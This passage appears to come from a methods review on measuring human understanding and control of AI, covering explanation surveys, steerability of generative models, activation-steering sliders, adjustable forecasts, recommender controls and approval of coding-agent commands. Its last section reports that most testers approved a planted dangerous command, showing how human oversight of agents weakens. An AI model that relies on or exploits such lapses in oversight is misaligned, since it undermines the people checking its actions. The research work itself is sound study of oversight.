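Giving some people an empty explanation can also expose the gap. Shymanski and colleagues asked 189 Americans to choose the best age for imaginary people to claim their state pension. During practice, one group read reasons such as "This person has a long lifespan, so they should file later", another read statements that merely repeated the answer, and a third read nothing. In the test that followed, choices were off by an average of 2.5 years in the group given reasons, 3.1 in the group given empty explanations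 and 2.9 in the group given none. The difference between the first two groups was significant, yet their satisfaction with the AI agent was the same to within half a point on a seven-point scale.

The questions in that comparison were part of the problem. One of them was "I enjoyed the AI agent", and people can enjoy an agent without learning anything from it. People who rated the explanations as more helpful did make smaller errors (a correlation of −0.32), but the ratings didn't clearly differ between the real explanations and the empty ones. People who were doing well may have credited the explanations regardless of what they contained.

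### Wording, order and agreement

Some people tend to agree with whatever they read. All eight statements in the Explanation Satisfaction Scale are favourable, so someone can score 32 out of 40 by ticking "agree" every time, without thinking about the explanation. Hoffman and colleagues originally included one unfavourable statement, that the explanation "contains irrelevant details", but dropped it because their raters found it confusing.

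Mixing favourable and unfavourable statements cancels out this bias only if there are equal numbers of each. Silva and colleagues' survey has 20 favourable statements and ten unfavourable ones, which are scored in reverse. A person who answers 6 out of 7 to everything therefore scores 140, while a neutral score is 120. It also takes a moment's thought to disagree with an unfavourable statement such as "I would not understand how to apply the explanations". It is often simpler to replace agree/disagree statements with questions such as "How clear or unclear was the reason for the decision?", with answers from "very unclear" to "very clear".

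People may also answer a different question from the one the researcher meant. In the study by Truss and colleagues, 59 per cent of participants said they used explainable-AI tools at least weekly. That is hard to believe of a general online sample, and many of them were probably thinking of chatbots. Trying the questions on five or six people first, and asking them to explain each question in their own words, will catch most such misreadings.

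The order of questions also changes the answers. Ratings that people give before a test reflect the explanation, while ratings they give afterwards also reflect how hard the test felt, so a paper should state which it reports. Waterschoot and Tintarev used the ratings given afterwards to compare explanations. The order of conditions matters too. In the chart study, the gain in perceived understanding depended on whether people first saw the charts with or without text. Because everyone saw both versions, they could easily have guessed which one the researchers hoped would do better.

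### What questionnaires are right for

A person's own report is the best available measure of some things, including effort and acceptance. To measure effort, Miura and colleagues used the NASA Task Load Index, on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Two loan officers might make equally good decisions with a new screen while one of them ends the day exhausted, and accuracy scores would not show the difference. The bank also needs to ask about acceptance, because applicants may find a letter insulting, or officers may resent a system that overrules them, even if they understand everything.

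Questionnaires can also help explain a disappointing test result. When explanations made no difference to people's understanding of the restaurant system, Waterschoot and Tintarev suspected that participants had learned enough from the friends' ratings and ignored the rest. They suggest that later studies ask people which information they used. The bank should ask applicants the same about its letter, to find out whether they skipped the explanation and need a better layout, or read it, still got the questions wrong and need a better explanation.

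## Measuring how well people can steer generative models

A loan officer who asks a language model to draft the applicant's letter may feel in control throughout and still not get the letter he had in mind. Researchers can't detect this by asking how much control he felt or by rating the letter's quality, since a well-written letter may not be the one he wanted. They have to compare the letter with his goal, which they can't see and he may struggle to put into words. Most studies avoid this problem by giving people a goal, such as a picture to copy.

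### What the model can't produce and what the user can't reach

Suppose the bank's designer wants a picture of one of its branches on a rainy evening. She would give her ideal picture 10 out of 10. The best picture the image model can make would get an 8, but after an hour of prompting she settles for a 5.

Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, split this shortfall into two parts. In simplified notation,

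R(ideal) − R(user) = [R(ideal) − R(model)] + [R(model) − R(user)],

where R(ideal) is the person's rating of the best output imaginable, R(model) her rating of the best output the model can produce, and R(user) her rating of what she actually gets. The first bracket is the producibility gap, here 2 points, and the second is the steerability gap, here 3. They call for different remedies. Better training data might close the producibility gap, while the steerability gap may need a better interface.

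A small steerability gap isn't enough to make a model good. A model that could produce only one picture would have no gap, because everyone would get the best it could do, but almost nobody would want that picture. Vafa and colleagues showed a milder version of this problem by limiting one image model's random seeds, the starting numbers that make the same prompt produce different pictures. With fewer seeds, people came closer to their targets, but the model was less able to match pictures from other models.

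The steerability gap is hard to measure directly because nobody can search everything a model could produce for the picture the designer would like best. The researchers instead sample a picture from the model, show it to a person and ask them to reproduce it with the same model. Because the model has already made this picture, a perfect copy is possible and the producibility gap is zero. Any difference between the copy and the target is the steerability gap, and other people can rate its size.

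### Copying pictures and headlines

The main experiment covered ten image models. The researchers made 554 target pictures from random captions, and 277 people tried to copy them, with five prompts per target. Separate raters then judged how satisfied they would be with each copy if they had wanted the target. The raters would have been unsatisfied with 60 per cent of the copies, including 27 per cent with which they would have been very unsatisfied, and very satisfied with 10 per cent.

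Revising the prompt helped only modestly. Raters judged the fifth attempt closer to the target than the first 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The figure ranged from 51 per cent for one version of Stable Diffusion 3 to 74 per cent for Photon-flash.

Poor descriptions were only part of the problem. For 54 per cent of first prompts, raters thought the prompt described the target better than it described the picture the model made from it. Perfect copies would also have given a figure of about 50 per cent, because raters couldn't have told the two pictures apart, but most copies were plainly imperfect. This suggests that people had often described the target reasonably well and the model had made something else.

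The 60 per cent figure probably exaggerates how often users would end up disappointed, because it includes early attempts that they would throw away. People also didn't know the target's random seed, so even the original caption would have given them a somewhat different picture. Letting them choose a seed made no significant difference, but they would still have had to guess the right one. Anyone who repeats the study should also have raters judge pictures made from the original caption with a new seed, since users can't reasonably be expected to do much better.

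Some of the improvement over five attempts was luck. On a software measure of similarity, people's best attempt scored 23 per cent higher than their first, but the best of five attempts will usually beat the first even if somebody changes the prompt at random. To estimate this effect, Vafa and colleagues had a language model write variations of each person's first prompt without access to the target or the resulting pictures. With the same number of rewrites as people had, the model's best picture achieved 52 per cent of the human improvement, and with 20 rewrites it achieved 87 per cent. Any study that gives people several attempts should include this comparison, because it takes little effort and without it a researcher can easily mistake repeated guessing for learning.

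A smaller study applied the same test to five language models. Sixty-two people saw an ordinary news headline and a version that the model had rewritten in a particular style, and tried to get the model to produce the rewritten version. Raters were very satisfied with only 17 per cent of the results, and people's last attempt was closer to the target than their first no more often than chance. But participants weren't allowed to use the target's words unless they also appeared in the original headline. This rule stops people from dictating the answer, but it also stops them from telling the model which words to use, which is what a real user would try first.

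### Choosing instead of describing

People who struggle to describe the picture they want may do better by choosing between pictures. In a further experiment with 500 people, Vafa and colleagues had some participants write one prompt and then, in each round, choose between their current picture and two variations on it. For one group the variations were random. For another, software trained on simulated users decided how different the variations should be, based on the round and whether the user had just accepted a suggestion.

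| How people steered | Ordinary images: average gain in similarity | Ordinary images: last closer than first | Tile patterns: average gain in similarity | Tile patterns: last closer than first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 0.025 | 55% | 0.029 | 56% |
| Choosing among random variations | 0.040 | 62% | 0.053 | 67% |
| Choosing among trained suggestions | 0.053 | 74% | 0.072 | 71% |

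The trained suggestions more than doubled the average gain, but some of this advantage comes from the scoring. People who chose among pictures could keep a good one until the end, while people who rewrote prompts got a new picture each time and were scored on the last, even if an earlier one was better. A fairer comparison would let both groups submit their favourite. The simulated users also judged similarity with the same software measure that scored the real users, which could favour the trained suggestions over the random ones.

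The results are more out of date than the method, because all these models are old by the standards of late 2026. The ten image models date from 2022 to 2024, the language models date from 2024, and the suggestion experiment used Stable Diffusion 1.4, which is older than most of them. Nobody seems to have published a rerun with current models. Newer models may well do better, since the oldest model in the main study, DALL-E 2, came last. The test also allowed only text prompts, although some models had other controls, such as repainting part of a picture.

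### Counting attempts and replaying prompts

*ArtWhisperer* (Vodrahalli and Zou, 2023) defines steerability as the expected number of attempts a person needs to get an adequate result. In its online game, players tried to match a target picture and saw a similarity score from 0 to 100 after each prompt. The game recorded 51,026 attempts by about 2,250 players on 191 targets.

To estimate the number of attempts, they sorted scores into five bands and counted how often players moved from one band to another. If there were only three bands, and a player had a one-in-two chance of moving from low to middle on each attempt, that step would take two attempts on average. If the chance of moving from middle to high were one in four, the next step would take four, for an expected total of six. The real calculation also allows for players who drop to a lower band or skip one.

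This measure is easy to interpret, and a designer can compare six attempts with ten. But it assumes that a player's chances depend only on the current score, so it doesn't account for what people learn as they play. It also assumes that players who gave up would have done as well as those who carried on. Some targets were photographs from Wikipedia that the model might have been unable to reproduce, so the count mixes the steerability gap with the producibility gap.

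Players improved their score with about 49 per cent of their edits. They could return to their best prompt, so the average score still rose from 52 on the first attempt to 70 on the best. Images of cities, nature and famous people took the fewest attempts, while fantasy and other AI-generated art took the most. When GPT-4 played the game, it needed no more attempts than people did. Steerability therefore depends on both the model and its user, and a figure from novices may not apply to professional designers.

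Skill with one model may not carry over to the next. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) had 1,893 people try to copy stock images in ten attempts, using either DALL-E 2 or its successor, DALL-E 3. The average score for similarity to the originals was 0.0164 higher with DALL-E 3, a modest gain of about a fifth of a standard deviation.

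The researchers then ran everyone's prompts again on the other model. Prompts written for DALL-E 2 scored 0.0084 higher on DALL-E 3, the gain from the better model alone. Prompts written for DALL-E 3 scored a further 0.0079 higher, because the people writing them had seen what it could do and had written longer descriptions. These longer prompts brought no clear benefit on DALL-E 2. Jahani and colleagues conclude that about half of the gain came from users adapting. That share is very uncertain, since the p-value for the users' part (0.024) implies that this part could be anywhere from roughly 0.001 to 0.015. But replaying prompts is a good way to separate the effect of a better model from that of better prompting, and it requires only computing time.

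A third group used DALL-E 3 with its default setting, in which GPT-4 silently rewrote each prompt before the image model received it. This reduced the gain from the newer model by 58 per cent, because the rewrites often added details or changed the meaning. Rewriting had looked useful in the study by Vafa and colleagues, but only the best of several rewrites counted there. Rewriting a prompt seems much safer if the user can see the results and reject them.

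### Requests as points in a space

Comparing a copy with its target shows how far apart they are, but not what went wrong. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025; presented at the AAAI conference in 2026) gets more detail by scoring each text on four attributes: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Each score is calculated with a fixed formula and scaled from 0 to 1, so every text becomes a point in four dimensions, and a request to change the text becomes a move from one point to another.

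Suppose the loan officer wants to turn a customer leaflet into a briefing for specialist colleagues. The briefing should be much harder to read than the leaflet but no more formal. The leaflet is at (0.4, 0.5) on difficulty and formality, and his goal is (0.8, 0.5). The model produces a text at (0.7, 0.8).

The steering error is the straight-line distance from the result to the goal:

√((0.8 − 0.7)² + (0.5 − 0.8)²) = √0.10 ≈ 0.32.

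Miscalibration is the error along the requested direction, divided by the size of the requested change. The officer asked for 0.4 more difficulty and got 0.3, so miscalibration is 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25. The side-effect share, which Chang and colleagues call orthogonality, is the movement at right angles to the request, divided by the total movement. Formality also rose by 0.3, which he hadn't asked for. The text therefore moved √(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.42 in total, and the side-effect share is 0.3 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 0.71.

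If the model had instead produced a text at (0.5, 0.5), the steering error would have been almost the same (0.30), but the miscalibration would have been 0.75 and the side-effect share zero. The officer could fix that text by asking for more of the same change, whereas his actual draft needs a second instruction that undoes part of the first.

A side-effect share of 0.71 means that the text moved at 45 degrees to the requested direction. It doesn't mean that 71 per cent of the change was unwanted, since the wanted and unwanted movements in the example were equal. Because the measure divides by the total movement, a text that barely changes can score 1 if its only change was in the wrong attribute. The share should therefore always be reported next to the steering error.

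### How far language models drift off course

Chang and colleagues tested models from the GPT, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen families, released between 2023 and 2025, on 64 texts with 32 goals each. Every goal changed three of the four attributes. The median steering error was 0.45 for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and 0.43 for GPT-4.1, compared with 0.77 for picking attribute levels at random. Larger models were better calibrated, but their side effects were hardly smaller. Even Llama 3.3, which had the lowest median side-effect share of any model, had a median of 0.72, about the same as the share for the officer's briefing.

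The models tended to change difficulty and formality together. Llama 3.3's median error was 0.40 when it was prompted to raise or lower both, but 0.54 when it was prompted to change them in opposite directions. A benchmark made of common requests would miss much of this, because people ask for "longer and more formal" far more often than for "shorter and more formal". Chang and colleagues therefore sampled goals evenly across the space. This helps find weaknesses, but the results are a poor guide to how often users will run into them.

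They then tried three remedies on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. More detailed prompts cut median miscalibration from 0.67 to 0.44 but left side effects severe. Generating several rewrites and keeping the one closest to the goal worked better. With four attempts, the small model's median error fell to 0.40, lower than that of any larger model on a single attempt. But each further doubling of attempts cut the error by at most 0.03. Software could also pick the best rewrite only because it knew the goal's exact coordinates, whereas the loan officer would have to read every rewrite.

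The last remedy was to retrain the model with reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for keeping the steering error small. The researchers used an easier task with only two attributes, difficulty and formality, and asked the model to change one of them. The table gives averages.

| Small Llama model | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side-effect share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
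| Best of 128 attempts | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Retrained to reduce steering error | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Retrained to reduce side effects only | 0.39 | 1.46 | 0.03 |

Retraining on the steering error made the model much better at doing what the prompt asked, but didn't reduce side effects. The original model's share of side effects is low partly because it returned the text unchanged in 13 per cent of cases, which can't produce any. Training against side effects alone (last row) nearly eliminated them but ruined the model's ability to make the requested change.

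Chang and colleagues also report that retraining almost closed the gap in side effects between requests for matching changes and requests for opposite ones, which they see as a sign of more independent control. But the gap closed mainly because results for matching changes, the easier requests, got worse. The share for matching changes rose from 0.22 to 0.32, while the share for opposite changes barely moved, from 0.33 to 0.32.

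No people took part in these tests. A template turned each goal into a prompt such as "make this slightly more formal", with "slightly" for small changes and "much" for large ones. The results measure how models respond to one style of instruction, without any follow-up. A person might write a better or worse prompt, and would probably notice the stiff tone of the first draft and ask for a second. To measure how well people can steer a model, researchers would have to show them a text and a goal, let them write their own prompts over several rounds, and calculate the same three numbers.

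The four attributes are also broad. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) benchmarked models on requests at several levels of detail and found that control weakened as the requested behaviour became more specific.

### Sliders connected to the inside of a model

People can steer a language model through its activations as well as through prompts. Activations are the long lists of numbers that represent text inside the model as it processes it. Researchers can compare the activations for formal and informal texts, find the direction in which they differ, and push the model in that direction while it writes. This technique, called activation steering, suits a slider because the strength of the push is a single number, whereas a prompt can only describe the strength in words such as "slightly".

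Steering often affects more than its target. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a test suite, SteerScope, and ran 23 steering methods, including prompting and retraining, on two small Gemma 2 models from 2024. They measured how clearly the output expressed a requested concept and how much each method damaged other things, such as fluency, mathematics, general knowledge and resistance to misuse. Any method acting on activations that expressed the concept more strongly than a well-written prompt also did more damage overall.

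On the smaller model, for example, prompting raised concept expression by 0.96 on a two-point scale and lowered answer relevance by 0.11. One of the strongest activation methods raised expression by 1.31 but lowered relevance by 0.48. Users will differ on whether the extra expression is worth the lost relevance, and the overall damage score gives equal weight to eleven measures that few users would value equally. Language models also did much of the scoring. But *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) also found that activation steering gave less relevant and less coherent answers than prompting. It scored 44 for relevance, against about 80 for prompting, and 49 for coherence, against about 88.

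In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), 190 people gave more than 7,000 ratings of texts that researchers had steered towards six emotions. Readers perceived five of the emotions more strongly as the steering got stronger, but beyond a certain strength they found the texts harder to understand. A designer can use such ratings to set the maximum strength on a steering slider.

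### What happens when people get the sliders

Very few studies have let people use these controls, and each addresses a different question. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave 19 people a chatbot with a panel showing what the model had inferred about their age, gender, education and social class. Users could correct these guesses and see how the chatbot's answers changed. After six exchanges, the guesses about age, gender and education were right 78 per cent of the time.

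The controls clearly changed the output, sometimes in unexpected ways. One man asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, set his social class to "low" and got eight days. Nearly half the participants found biased answers like this, and participants reported feeling more in control. But Chen and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone got closer to the answer they wanted, so the study is better evidence that such a panel can expose a model's assumptions than that it helps people steer the model. Another limitation is that most participants were students or researchers.

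*Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Passarella-Ward et al., 2025) came closer to measuring steerability with people's own goals. Fourteen participants first rated their preferences from 1 to 10 on scales such as budget to luxury. They then planned presents, holidays, restaurant visits and meals with four versions of a chatbot. The researchers compared each answer with Yelp reviews to score how strongly it leaned toward one end of a scale, then correlated the scores with participants' stated preferences.

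The correlation was 0.46 when people had a slider and 0.11 when they could only write prompts, although they felt no more in control with the slider. In a third version, people chose between sample answers and the software set the slider for them. This version had the highest correlation, 0.59, but the slider setting had almost no relationship with the content of the answers. When the setting was wrong, people corrected it in words, so the high correlation may be due more to their prompts than to the slider.

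The evidence for these differences is weaker than it looks. The reported p-values imply that the researchers counted several answers from each person as separate observations. With 14 independent observations, a correlation of 0.46 wouldn't be statistically significant. The comparison also favoured the slider, because it controlled the same preference the researchers measured. Somebody who only wrote prompts might have cared more about the restaurant's location than its price.

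*DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) uses the model to choose what the sliders control. The system generates 30 versions of a text, finds the main ways in which their activations differ, and turns these into labelled sliders, such as "urgency" or "directness". Sixteen people revised drafts with the sliders and with ordinary prompts. Their median rating for effort was 2 out of 7 with the sliders and 6 with prompts, and they took 3.2 minutes per task with the sliders and 5.7 with prompts. They rated their success at 6 either way.

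Participants weren't convinced that each slider changed only what its label described, which fits the side effects seen in the automated tests. They also judged their own success. Independent raters could compare the final drafts with the goals participants wrote down before they saw the sliders. That would show whether people achieved those goals or just came to like what the sliders offered.

### When people's goals change

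That distinction complicates every test in this field, because a change of mind isn't necessarily a failure. Fifteen of the 16 people who used the sliders said they wouldn't have thought of asking for the same changes in a prompt. One of them wanted a description of a storm to feel more uncomfortable but couldn't name the quality until they found a slider marked "dissonance", which they liked.

Others have seen the same thing in longer projects. *Vibe coding* (2025) analysed videos of people writing software by talking to an AI. Most started with an objective, but in every video their ideas developed as they judged what the AI had made. One person removed a feature the AI had added and noticed that a login button was missing. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) includes this process in a formal model of conversation, in which users can ask only for what they already know they want. For example, someone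 asks for a poem about an animal, gets one about a dog and realises the animal should be a pet.

A test with a fixed target would count the poem about a dog as a hit or a miss, but would not measure its main value, which was to help the person work out what to ask for next. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) describes a tool designed to give this kind of help. It asks people questions they can answer by choosing pictures. People using the tool mostly alternated between answering questions and generating images, rarely edited the written requirements by hand, and discovered some of their preferences along the way.

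Copying also differs from ordinary use in two ways that bias the results in opposite directions, and nobody knows which effect is larger. The designer who wants a branch on a rainy evening would accept thousands of different pictures, but a participant has to match one target, down to details nobody would care about. This makes steering look harder than it is. However, the participant can compare the two pictures side by side and see exactly what is wrong. The designer has only a vague idea to compare her picture with, which may make real steering harder than the test suggests.

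A study of the loan officer's letters could measure both fixed and changing goals. He would write down what he wanted before he started and again after he finished, and colleagues who didn't know which system he had used would judge the letter against both statements. If it met only the later one, the researcher could wait a day and then show him that letter next to one that met his original request, without saying which was which. The system probably helped him find a better goal if he still preferred his final letter, but he probably settled for what he could get if he preferred the other.

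## Measuring what happens when people can change a prediction or recommendation

Only the loan officer can judge whether a letter is the one he wanted. His changes to a risk estimate are easier to check, because borrowers eventually repay or default. Suppose the bank gives him a slider that moves the model's estimate by up to five points either way. The bank can measure whether he uses the slider, whether that changes any decisions, and whether the new decisions are better.

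The three answers can be very different. Suppose the bank tests the slider on 1,000 loans from before it had the model, so that it knows who repaid. The officer changes 300 estimates, a usage rate of 30 per cent. Only 60 of those changes move an estimate across the bank's 20 per cent limit, so the slider changes 6 per cent of decisions. Of those 60 changed decisions, 28 correct a mistake and 32 introduce one. The bank ends up with four more wrong decisions than if it had used the model alone, even though the officer used the slider often and may have felt in charge.

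Many experiments report whether people agree to use a model if they can change its output. Their willingness matters to a company trying to get staff to adopt a system, but it isn't evidence that the changes help.

### The adjustable forecast

People often reject a model that predicts better than they do once they learn that it makes mistakes, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested whether giving people a little control would overcome it in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016, in print 2018).

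In the first study, 288 people in a university laboratory predicted how 20 real American high-school students had ranked on a maths test, on a scale from 0 to 100. They had nine facts about each student. A statistical model used the same facts, and participants learned that it was off by 17.5 points on average. They could earn up to $5 for accurate predictions.

Three of the four groups had to choose before they started whether to use the model or their own judgement. Among people who couldn't change the model's predictions, 32 per cent chose it, compared with 76 per cent of those who could move each prediction by up to 10 points and 73 per cent of those who could overrule 10 of the 20 predictions. The fourth group didn't have to choose, and could use every prediction as they liked. All three groups with some control made smaller errors than the group without any.

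A second study, with 816 people online, varied how large a change they could make. An earlier draft by Dietvorst and colleagues also includes an experiment in which 1,040 people predicted how US states ranked by number of airline passengers.

| Experiment | Chose a model they couldn't change | Chose a model they could change |
|---|---|---|
| Maths ranks, laboratory | 32% | 76% (up to 10 points each); 73% (any 10 of 20 predictions) |
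| Maths ranks, online | 47% | 71% (up to 10 points); 71% (up to 5); 68% (up to 2) |
| Airline passengers, online | 47% | 75% (up to 5 ranks each); 77% (any 10 of 20 predictions) |

Letting people change the model's predictions by up to two points raised uptake by 21 percentage points. People who had this option changed the predictions by only 1.3 points on average, which was too little to much improve a model that is off by 17.5. The benefit came from people's willingness to use the model.

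The airline experiment shows why uptake can't be used as a measure of accuracy. People who could overrule 10 predictions chose the model far more often than people with no control, but their predictions were no more accurate. Those who accepted the model made large changes to its predictions, and those who refused it predicted unusually badly. The published article seems to mention this experiment only as a replication of the effect on people's choices, so someone who reads only the article could easily miss that accuracy didn't improve.

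The name "algorithm aversion" may also be too narrow, because people seem to want some say over any forecast they know to be imperfect, whether it comes from a model or a person. In a further experiment with about 2,000 people, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some participants a model's predictions and others another person's. Letting participants adjust the predictions raised the share who chose to use them from 46 to 69 per cent for the model and from 21 to 41 per cent for the person.

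### Limited and unlimited changes

In the experiments so far, people could refuse the model, so the group averages mix the effects of refusing it and changing it. Dietvorst and colleagues separated these effects in their third study, in which 818 people had to use the model for ten predictions. Some couldn't change it, some could move each prediction by up to 10 points, and some could change it freely.

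People who could change the model, whether freely or within a limit, were more satisfied than people who could not, and the limit made no detectable difference to their satisfaction. The limit did seem to protect their accuracy. People who could change the model freely were significantly less accurate than the model alone, while those with the limit were about as accurate as the model.

Participants then learned how far off they had been and chose a method for ten more predictions. The average error was 17.9 points for those who chose limited changes, 20.3 for unlimited changes, 18.2 for the unchanged model and 24.5 for their own judgement. Because participants chose their own method, these averages partly reflect differences between the people who chose each one. But participants were randomly offered either the limited or the unlimited version, and those offered the limited version did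 better overall.

When people could make only limited changes to a good model's forecasts, their forecasts stayed close to the model's but were no more accurate. All the participants were lay people who had no information about the students beyond what the model used. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that tight limits may do harm when forecasters have important information of their own.

### Does showing the model's logic do the same job?

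In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) tested whether people want control only because they can't see how the model works. They had 280 people predict hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, the time and the type of day. Participants learned that the model was off by about 80 bicycles on average. About a third could not change its predictions, about a third could move each one by up to 50 bicycles, and the rest could change them freely. Half of the participants also saw the model's input–output curves.

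| Permitted change | Chose the model | Average error, logic hidden | Average error, logic shown | Average error, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 137 | 122 | 128 |
| Up to 50 bicycles | 73.9% | 113 | 106 | 110 |
| Unlimited | No choice offered | 103 | 97 | 100 |

Letting people adjust the model's predictions raised the share who chose it by about 23 percentage points, clearly replicating the earlier result. Showing them the model's logic made little difference. 64 per cent chose the model when they could see the curves and 60 per cent when they couldn't. The 95 per cent interval for this difference, calculated from these figures, runs from about −11 to 18 points, so a useful effect is still possible. Errors were lower with the curves in all three groups, but this difference wasn't statistically significant either (p = 0.09). Bohlen and colleagues calculate that a reliable test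 of an effect this small would need 1,289 people. People also saw the curves before they made any predictions, when they had little reason to study them.

Every group had a higher average error than the model's own, which was about 80, even the people who saw all its predictions and could have accepted them. Only 68 of the 280 participants beat the model. All but one of those 68 had access to its predictions, so some people's changes were useful.

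The group averages hide where the remaining error came from. If a share p of a group uses the model, then

average error = p × (error of those who use it) + (1 − p) × (error of those who refuse it).

In the first group, people who accepted the model had to submit its predictions unchanged, so their average error should have been about 80. Since the whole group averaged 128, those who refused the model must have been off by about 179 on average. If those who refused it in the second group were equally inaccurate, the people there who used the model, and could change its predictions by up to 50 bicycles, were off by about 85.

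This estimate is rough because it assumes that the researchers scored the predictions that counted towards people's pay, and that the same kind of people refused in both groups. But it fits the earlier finding about limits. The second group's average of 110 seems to come mostly from the quarter of people who wouldn't use the model, rather than from bad adjustments. People with unlimited freedom couldn't refuse to look at the model, which probably explains why they had the lowest average error even though their changes took them further from 80. A company that looked only at the ranking of the groups would conclude that limits do harm, when the option to refuse the model was probably the larger problem.

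### Choosing the model instead of changing its output

The loan officer could also influence the model earlier, when the bank builds it. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in a paper also called *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, call this process control. They distinguish it from outcome control, which lets people decide how to use the predictions. Letting people choose which algorithm to train made them more willing to use the result, but letting them change which inputs it used did not. Giving people both process and outcome control worked no better than giving them either alone.

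This evidence doesn't support ranking the kinds of control. Cheng and Chouldechova also repeated the adjustable-forecast experiment on two recruitment platforms, Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, but only partly confirmed its results, and they discuss how hard it is to replicate such studies with crowd workers. The later successful replication by Bohlen and colleagues suggests that the basic effect is real, but its size evidently depends on who takes part.

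Some evidence supports letting people choose the model. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites earlier work in which choosing the forecasting model increased people's satisfaction and reduced later adjustments. People didn't always choose the best model, but they were often good at avoiding the worst. If the bank offered its officers three models it had already tested, they could gain a sense of control with little opportunity to do damage.

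### When people's corrections make predictions worse

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) used the same maths-test task with 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students. For each block of five predictions, participants chose whether to get them from the model or from another person, knowing that the two were equally accurate on average. One group had to submit the predictions they received, while the other could change them as much as they wanted.

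People who couldn't make changes chose the model 66 per cent of the time, and the option to make changes raised this by 7 percentage points. This increase was much smaller than in the earlier experiments, but people here had to choose between two sources of help and couldn't choose to work alone. The evidence is weaker than the p-value of 0.01 suggests, because the p-value seems to have been calculated as if each person's four choices were independent.

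When people could change the predictions, the average error rose slightly, from 17.4 to 18.0 points, but their confidence in their predictions also rose, from 41 to 48 out of 100.

Participants changed 63 per cent of the predictions, but they were no better at correcting the worst ones. They changed 60 per cent of the predictions with the largest errors and 64 per cent of the rest, and their changes to the worst predictions were smaller (9.6 points, against 11.3 for the rest). Sele and Chugunova conclude that people failed to act as an "emergency brake", and question laws that rely on human oversight to ensure the quality of decisions.

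The conclusion is fair for this task, but the task gave people almost no chance to spot the model's worst errors. Those errors presumably concerned students who had done much better or worse than others with the same nine facts, and participants couldn't identify these students because they saw only those facts. A loan officer who can call an employer or ask about a strange entry in a file can get information that the model lacks. An experiment on oversight should give participants such information in a known share of cases and measure whether they make larger changes in those cases than in the others.

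### Buttons that may do little

An officer who moves a slider immediately sees the number change. Controls on recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts or products that people see next, rarely show their effect so quickly. For example, someone who presses "dislike" on YouTube can't tell whether that changed any of the next hundred recommendations.

*Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), an audit for the Mozilla Foundation, tested whether YouTube's controls change what it recommends. The audit combined a randomised experiment with a machine-learning model. Its 22,722 volunteers shared data through a tool called RegretsReporter, and the analysis covered about 568 million videos. Mozilla concluded that the controls don't really work. The dislike button had minimal effects, according to the Washington Examiner's *YouTube 'dislike' button rarely shifts recommendations,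 study finds*, and users believed that the controls didn't affect what they saw.

Randomisation is essential here, because people press "dislike" when they are getting videos they dislike. Comparing them with people who never press it would make even a good button look harmful. Comparing the same people before and after would have the opposite fault, since a run of bad recommendations often ends by itself. A researcher needs a group whose button presses have no effect on the recommender. If these people get 30 unwanted videos per 1,000 recommendations, and people with a working button get 24, the button prevents

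1 − 24 ÷ 30 = 20 per cent

of the unwanted videos.

The answer also depends on what counts as unwanted. TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want* reports a YouTube spokesperson's reply that the researchers had misunderstood the buttons, which are meant to stop a particular video or channel, not a whole topic. This is a reasonable objection to the measure but a weak defence of the design, because a button that works as its engineers intended still fails people who press it to get rid of a topic and find that it removes one video. Researchers can address the objection by asking people beforehand what they expect a button to do, then reporting its effect on the video, the channel and the topic separately.

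Volunteers for a project about regrettable recommendations are probably more dissatisfied than the average viewer. That matters little for the randomised comparison, because every group contains the same sort of people, but it means the survey of 2,757 participants can't show how much control YouTube's users in general feel they have. The audit is also four years old, and the buttons may work differently now.

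A control that does nothing can still make people feel better, as a placebo does. The two-point limit in the maths experiment came close to this, since it hardly changed the predictions but made people much more willing to use them. To measure the placebo effect separately, a researcher can give one group no slider, another a working slider and a third a slider that moves on the screen but doesn't change the result. The difference between the first and third groups is the placebo effect, and the difference between the second and third is the effect of the working control. Because the third group is misled about their slider, the researcher should tell them the truth afterwards and should never use this design on real loans.

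### Approving and interrupting AI agents

An AI agent uses tools to take actions, such as editing files or sending messages, so people may need to control it while it works. Companies that run agents have records of millions of approvals and interruptions. Unlike laboratory studies, these records show what people do in real use, but they seldom show whether an approval or interruption was the right decision.

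Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask the user's permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company thinks many people are approving by reflex, which may well be true, but the approval rate doesn't prove it. If one command in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99 per cent of requests, only one percentage point fewer than somebody who approves them all without reading. Measuring how many of the dangerous commands each reviewer stops would distinguish them.

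Anthropic had an outside firm run a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, who didn't know which part of their behaviour was being measured. In each session, the study replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

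This is a much better measure than the approval rate. But the testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code at risk, so they may have been more careless than real users. People who reached 50 requests may also have clicked faster than the others from the start. Anthropic published the study to justify replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, so a replication by a group with no product to promote would be useful.

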